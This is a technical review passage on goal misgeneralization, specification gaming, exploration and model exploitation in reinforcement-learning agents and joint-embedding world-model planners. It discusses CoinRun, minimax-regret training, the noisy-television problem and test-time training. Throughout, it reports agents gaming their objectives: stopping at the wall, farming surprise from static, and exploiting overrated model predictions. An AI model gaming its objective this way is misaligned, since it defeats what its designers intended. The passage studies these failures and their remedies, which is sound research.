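$$\text{cost} = (x-10)^2 + w^2(x-4)^2, \qquad \text{lowest at } x = \frac{10+4w^2}{1+w^2}$$

| How strongly the encoder expresses the coin | Stores the coin's place: agent stops at | Remaining cost | Stores the gap: agent stops at | Remaining cost |
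|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($w=0$) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Weakly ($w=0.1$) | 10 | 0.36 | 9.9 | 0.36 |
| As strongly as the agent ($w=1$) | 10 | 36 | 7 | 18 |
| Strongly ($w=3$) | 10 | 324 | 4.6 | 32.4 |

If the encoder ignores the coin or represents it only weakly, the planner behaves like the PPO agent and runs to the wall. A strong representation of the coin brings the agent close to it only if the encoder stores the distance between them. With equal weights, the agent stops at position 7, away from both the coin and the wall.

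The strong encoder that stores the coin's place also sends the agent to the wall, but the remaining cost of 324 is a warning that the result doesn't match the image. An encoder that ignores the coin gives no such warning. (If the agent could push the coin, a strong encoder might lead it to push the coin to the wall, which would match the picture perfectly.)

The planner that ignores the coin behaves like the CoinRun agent, but its failure is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its training reward. This planner gets a perfect score on its stated cost, because the goal image and the encoder together specify "be at the wall" and the planner goes there.

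Training can still cause the mistake. If the coin is next to the wall in every recording used to train LeWorldModel's encoder, the wall's position is enough to predict the coin's, and the encoder may never learn to represent the coin separately. The encoder would then have learned the same coincidence that caused the PPO agent's mistake. DINO-WM's general-purpose encoder is more likely to represent a coin in an unusual place, though the coin may have little effect on the embedding.

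Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment in which both candidate goals were visible objects. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If a planner faced the same choice with a goal image of the agent at a yellow line, its choice would depend on whether its encoder gives more weight to colour or to shape.

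### Changing and inspecting the goal

Unlike the PPO agent, the planner can get a new goal without retraining. A new image that shows both the agent and the coin at 4 would send the agent to the coin in every row of the table, including the row where the encoder ignores the coin. But someone has to notice the problem and obtain such an image, which may be difficult if the agent has never been at 4.

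An operator can also inspect the goal before the agent moves, by encoding two pictures of the test level, one with the agent beside the coin and one with it at the wall, and comparing their costs. If the encoder ignores the coin, the cost is 36 beside the coin and 0 at the wall. With the strong encoder that stores the gap, the costs are 36 and 324. Researchers needed a specially modified game to find out what the PPO policy was pursuing, and relying on the critic's values would have led them to the wrong answer.

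This inspection only covers comparisons somebody thinks to make. A language model could perhaps suggest some. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) described a maze task to GPT-4 Turbo in which the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that training didn't separate the cheese from its location. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences between pairs of recorded attempts and used it to continue training a PPO agent. This improved results in most of their settings, but not when the cheese was always in exactly the same place.

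### How a learned goal can return

The planner loses some of these advantages once designers add trained parts. For example, they might replace plain distance with a trained cost that estimates the number of steps left to the goal. If every recording ends with the agent at the wall, frames near the wall will tend to get a low cost, wherever the coin is. Keys and chests could cause a similar problem. In recordings where keys are scarce, each key the agent picks up brings the end closer, so a trained cost may treat keys as progress even in mazes with more keys than the agent needs. Plain distance to an image of the opened chests would not have this learned bias, although it might favor extra keys if the image showed a full inventory.

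Proposal networks can also copy behavior from their training recordings. A network trained only on recordings of agents running right will probably propose running right, and the search can correct this only if it also tries plans that lead to the coin. Since PPO's policy and critic learned different wrong goals, a planner's proposal network and trained cost might also learn different wrong goals. An operator who has checked the cost would then still need to check the proposals.

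Some planners choose their own intermediate targets. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a component that estimates whether a target is feasible can reduce goal misgeneralization in these planners by rejecting bad targets. This should help against impossible targets, such as a position inside a wall, but it would not rule out a wrong target that is easy to reach, such as the end of a CoinRun level.

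### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a remedy for agents that do have a reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return of the agent's policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return under the intended goal. Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to different behaviour in only 1% of the levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may never correct such a small loss. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the regret under the worst possible mix:

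$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

If the policy ignores the coin, an adversary can choose a mix $\Lambda$ of only the levels where this matters, which could raise the regret to as much as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the same levels.

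They tested this with PPO agents in three gridworlds: cheese usually in a corner, cheese usually on a dish, and keys and chests. Standard training produced the wrong goal unless the levels that separate the two goals made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and keys tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner task, every regret-based method they tried worked at 1%. The strongest method makes new levels by editing existing ones and computes the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

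Computing regret exactly requires an algorithm that can solve each level. Without one, the adversary has to estimate regret from the best return the agent has achieved in a level. In keys and chests, this estimate made the level-editing method do worse than standard training. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance in a maze with few chests, so the adversary underestimates both the best possible return and the regret, and fails to select these mazes when it should.

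The method needs a reliable reward in the levels that separate the two goals, and a way to train in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that world models could supply such levels. A joint-embedding planner trained on fixed recordings has no reward and no choice of levels. Replacing the reward with embedding distance wouldn't help. If the encoder ignores the coin, the embedding distance to the goal is zero for an agent at the wall. Its regret is then zero in every level, so the adversary can't use regret to find the levels that separate the two goals.

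Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, developed a version of minimax regret that doesn't need a reward during training. They assume that somebody will supply a reward function later and that the agent will find the best policy for it inside the world model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret in any environment is then at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

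where $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, under the exploration policy that makes this error largest. Their algorithm, WAKER, therefore collects more data in environments where it estimates the model's error to be large. In their experiments, this produced more robust policies than several baselines. The bound itself is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100, and the bound falls below that only if $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is under about 0.25%.

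WAKER could plausibly improve a joint-embedding planner's predictor if the designers can choose where to collect data, but it doesn't address a misread goal. Rigter and colleagues assume that the latent state retains everything that could affect reward, and an encoder that ignores the coin violates this assumption. Moving the coin might then cause hardly any prediction error in the latent space, in which case WAKER wouldn't favour the levels where the coin has moved.

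Varying the coin's position in the recordings is easier to transfer to joint-embedding planners. It would make the encoder more likely to represent the coin separately from the wall, though it wouldn't determine how much the coin affects the distance between embeddings. Minimax regret fits best where designers train a cost on the planner's attempts in a simulator, because that training already uses a success signal and lets them choose the levels. The signal would have to detect whether the agent touched the coin, since one that only compared embeddings would repeat the encoder's error.

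## Do exploration failures carry over to planners trained on recorded data?

An agent can only learn from a reward it has found. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points, and random button presses almost never get that far. In Pitfall, treasures are rare and hazards reduce the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 20 billion frames per game, and its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times the human level. But it learned almost nothing useful in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or a third game, Venture.

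| Game and starting position | Random play | Human | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, normal start | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, positions from human play | 25 | 4,182 | 57 |
| Pitfall, normal start | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Pitfall, positions from human play | −349 | 5,999 | −801 |
| Venture, normal start | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 |

The zero in Pitfall suggests that MuZero learned to avoid losing points but not to find treasure.

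MuZero explores by choosing its moves partly at random, which varies its usual behaviour without directing it towards anything new. If every reward so far has been zero, a reward model that always predicts zero makes no errors, and the search has no reason to prefer one path over another. (DreamerV3's imagined rewards in AntMaze are the opposite error under similarly sparse feedback.)

Other reward-driven agents did better. In the same comparison, the model-free agents R2D2 and Ape-X scored 2,061 and 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, although neither scored above zero in Pitfall. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which receives a reward for novelty as well as the game's own reward, beat the human benchmark in all 57 games.

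### The noisy television

A reward for novelty is called an intrinsic reward because the agent computes it itself. The simplest version pays the agent for its world model's prediction error, on the theory that a surprising place is one the agent doesn't know yet. But some things stay surprising forever. Let $y$ be the next observation, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $f$ be the model's prediction. The expected squared error is

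$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - f)^2$$

Learning can shrink the second term to zero but doesn't affect the first. An agent in front of a television that shows random static can therefore collect intrinsic reward indefinitely without learning anything. This "noisy television" problem is a case of specification gaming because the designer wanted exploration but rewarded surprise.

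Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, pays for disagreement instead. It trains several networks to make the same prediction and rewards the agent for going where their answers differ. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *M3*, use this idea in an agent also known as Simulus. Its world model has four prediction heads, each trained on a different part of the data. If $P_i$ is the distribution predicted by head $i$ and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, their disagreement is

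$$D = \mathcal{H}\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} P_i\Big) - \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathcal{H}(P_i)$$

Suppose the television shows one of two pictures at random. After enough training, every head predicts 50% for each, so both terms are 0.69 and $D$ is zero. Suppose instead that two heads assign probability 1 to an unfamiliar door opening and two assign it probability 0. The average prediction is again 50%, but each head's entropy is zero, so $D$ is 0.69 and the agent is rewarded for trying the door. Once the agent has tried it often enough, the heads agree and the reward falls to zero.

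The M3 agent receives this bonus in imagination, on top of the predicted reward, so it can plan a route to an uncertain place before taking any real steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues report that it was the first world-model agent without decision-time planning to reach a human-level median score on Atari 100K, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game. It beat humans in 13 of 26 games. The agent combines several improvements, so exploration can't account for the whole score, and the benchmark includes neither Montezuma's Revenge nor Pitfall.

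### What recordings leave out

Exploring agents seek states where an ensemble's predictions disagree because they can collect data where the model is uncertain. A planner with a fixed model can't, so it makes sense for it to avoid those states. Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble penalty on Wall that discourages the planner from entering them.

Standard joint-embedding planners don't explore and have no reward that they could fail to find. Their corresponding weakness is gaps in the recorded data, where the predictor has to extrapolate. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) points out that even recordings that cover every place may be insufficient, because they contain one action per state while a planner compares many.

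Suppose a cart at position $x$ moves by its action $a$, so its next position is $x + a$. In every recording, the driver covers half the remaining distance to zero, so $a = -x/2$. All three of these models fit the recordings perfectly:

$$x' = x + a, \qquad x' = 0.5x, \qquad x' = 1.5x + 2a$$

Now a planner has to move the cart from 4 to 0. Using the first model, it correctly chooses $a = -4$. The second model predicts that actions have no effect, so the planner has no basis for choosing one. Using the third, the planner chooses $a = -3$ because the model predicts that the cart will reach 0, but the cart stops at 1. All three models would have zero validation loss on more recordings of this driver.

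Trying one extra action from the same state shows which model is correct. At $x = 4$, the recorded action of −2 moves the cart to 2. If somebody resets the cart to 4 and tries −1, it moves to 3, which only the first model predicts. *Two Actions from One State* trains a planner called Fork-JEPA on pairs of actions taken from the same state.

Experiments with real networks show the same problem. *pico-WAM* (2026) compared a model trained only on demonstrations with one also trained on branches. Both predicted the outcomes of expert actions about equally well. For random actions, the demonstration-only model had a larger average error than a zero-action baseline, and adding branch training cut this error to about a third.

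The amount of data matters less if it all shows the same behaviour. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), two copies of a latent dynamics model learned from the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 episodes from a robot policy. One copy got episodes from an early version of the policy, whose behaviour was more varied, and the other got episodes from the final version. The copy trained on the more varied episodes had lower prediction error at every horizon on both tasks. The researchers had kept the failed episodes, which also show what actions do. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026), planning in mazes improved with both the length of the recorded random walks and the share of the maze they covered.

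These problems don't make planners worse than other methods that learn from recordings. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compared several such methods and found that planning with a latent dynamics model coped well with poor data, needed less data and generalised best to new layouts.

### Errors that correct themselves

Dreamer and MuZero keep collecting data with their current policy, so they tend to visit states that their models overrate. MuZero plays its training games with the latest saved network, which it updates every 1,000 training steps. On Atari, it also trains more often on states where the search's value estimate differs most from the return that followed, so a state that the search badly overrated gets extra training once the agent has tried it.

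This mechanism corrects overestimates much better than underestimates, because an agent tries the actions its model overrates and discovers the error, but may never try the ones its model underrates. MuZero's failure in Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case, because its experience gave it no basis for predicting that any route would lead to reward.

Even an overestimate persists if the agent can't reach the place where the model is wrong. That may be why DreamerV3's imagined rewards in AntMaze kept growing while the agent collected new data. MuZero also keeps only its most recent 125,000 sequences of Atari play, so it eventually discards the evidence against a trick the agent has abandoned. Schrittwieser and colleagues didn't measure how often new data corrected an exploited error, so self-correction is only a reasonable inference from MuZero's design.

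A frozen joint-embedding planner lacks this mechanism. It can replan after a plan fails, but it uses the same predictor and can make the same mistake in the next episode. The Doom agent, the clearest case of exploitation by a reward-driven agent, also trained its policy against a model learned from recordings of random play. In this respect, it is closer to a frozen planner than to MuZero.

Fresh data also corrects only prediction errors, so it wouldn't stop the boat in CoastRunners from circling. It probably wouldn't help the agents trapped by a misleading embedding distance on TwoRoom either, since even a perfect predictor didn't help them.

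### Fine-tuning on the planner's own attempts

The obvious remedy is to execute the planner's plans and train the model on the results. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tested this on DINO-WM. A gradient-based planner planned from the starting states of expert recordings to their final states, a simulator executed the plans, and the model trained on the resulting states. The table gives success rates with replanning.

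| Task | Original model, gradient search | Fine-tuned on executed plans | Adversarial training | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on executed plans helped only on PointMaze, and even there it didn't reduce the optimism gap. Adversarial training did reduce the gap, without any new data from the environment. It slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. This smooths the objective that the planner minimizes. Missing data was therefore probably not the main cause of exploitation in gradient search. After the model learns that one plan is bad, the search may find another overrated plan nearby.

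We can learn little about CEM from this result, because CEM had almost no optimism gap on PointMaze to begin with. Data can still help when they address the actual error. For example, corrected position labels removed most of CEM's losses on Wall.

Learning during the task has produced larger gains. *AdaJEPA* updates the model after each executed chunk of actions and restores the original weights when the episode ends. On PushObj, a version of Push-T with differently shaped blocks, a model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape solved 28.1% of problems with that shape when frozen and 60.8% when it adapted. A frozen model trained on 16,000 recordings solved 43.5%. Recording more shapes still helped. With 16,000 recordings in total, an adapting model solved 51.9% of problems with unfamiliar shapes if the recordings covered four shapes and 45.8% if they covered one.

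To find out what such updates correct, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, executed nine different action blocks from the same simulator state. They split each prediction error into an offset $b$, shared by all nine, and a remainder $d(a)$ that depends on the action. If $z^+(a)$ is the true next embedding, the planner's distance to the goal $z_g$ is

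$$\lVert z^+(a) + b + d(a) - z_g\rVert = \lVert z^+(a) + d(a) - (z_g - b)\rVert$$

The offset therefore has the same effect as moving the goal. If the goal is at 10 and every prediction is 3 too high, a plan that ends at 7 has a predicted end of 10 and a cost of zero, so it beats the plan that really ends at 10. Unlike a constant added to every policy's return, a constant added to every predicted position can reverse the ranking.

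The offset made up 43% to 79% of the frozen model's error, depending on the shape. Niu and colleagues then planned with CEM, using various corrections:

| Model used for planning | Success, shape seen in training | Success, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| Adapted during the episode (predictor only) | 82.7% | 47.3% |
| The same, with the shared shift removed | 47.3% | 22.7% |
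| Frozen, plus that shared shift | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| Frozen, minus an offset estimated during the episode | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Frozen, minus the previous episode's offset | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Trained on 100 earlier episodes, then frozen | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| The same, plus adaptation during the episode | 86.7% | 77.3% |

The shared shift alone accounts for 91% of the gain from adaptation. Errors that depend on the action barely changed, probably because an episode contains at most 20 executed blocks and only one action in each state it visits. The cart had the same problem. On the new shape, training on 10 earlier episodes reduced the squared size of these errors by about 1%, and training on 100 reduced it by 18%.

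Carrying a correction over to the next episode can also do harm. Subtracting the previous episode's offset made the planner perform worse than leaving the model uncorrected, because the next episode usually needed a different correction. Niu and colleagues therefore combine a fast learner that resets after every episode with a slow one that learns across all episodes. With DINO-WM in RoboCasa, this raised the average success rate from 16.7% to 41.7%.

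Fine-tuning on ordinary recordings that match the task can also help. When Jia and colleagues did this for their RoboCasa tasks, CEM's successes out of 90 rose from 75 to 82 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA 2-AC. However, a robot that stood still succeeded 69 times out of 90.

So fresh data clearly improves joint-embedding planners, especially when the test differs from the recordings, but the evidence that it reduces exploitation is weaker. Niu and colleagues removed an error that made plans look better than they were. Unlike Tian and colleagues, they didn't execute the plan after every search iteration, so it is unclear whether a longer search would still have replaced good plans with bad ones. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proposes a full loop of collecting failures, fine-tuning the model and retraining the planner, but keeps its world models frozen while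 training its planners.

### Curiosity as a built-in drive

A planner could also collect its own data on purpose. LeCun lists curiosity among the drives that designers might build into the intrinsic cost. A curious agent could fill gaps in its recordings and test plans that its model scores too highly, but it would face the noisy television problem. If the cost rewarded surprise, the planner would search for action sequences that lead to static, and it would keep this preference permanently if the cost were immutable.

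A joint-embedding model might have some protection, because an encoder trained together with its predictor can leave unpredictable detail out of the embedding. A frozen general-purpose encoder would probably keep the television picture. Rewarding disagreement is safer than rewarding surprise, but a planner searching thousands of candidate sequences for high disagreement could find some on which the networks disagree for reasons other than missing knowledge of the environment.
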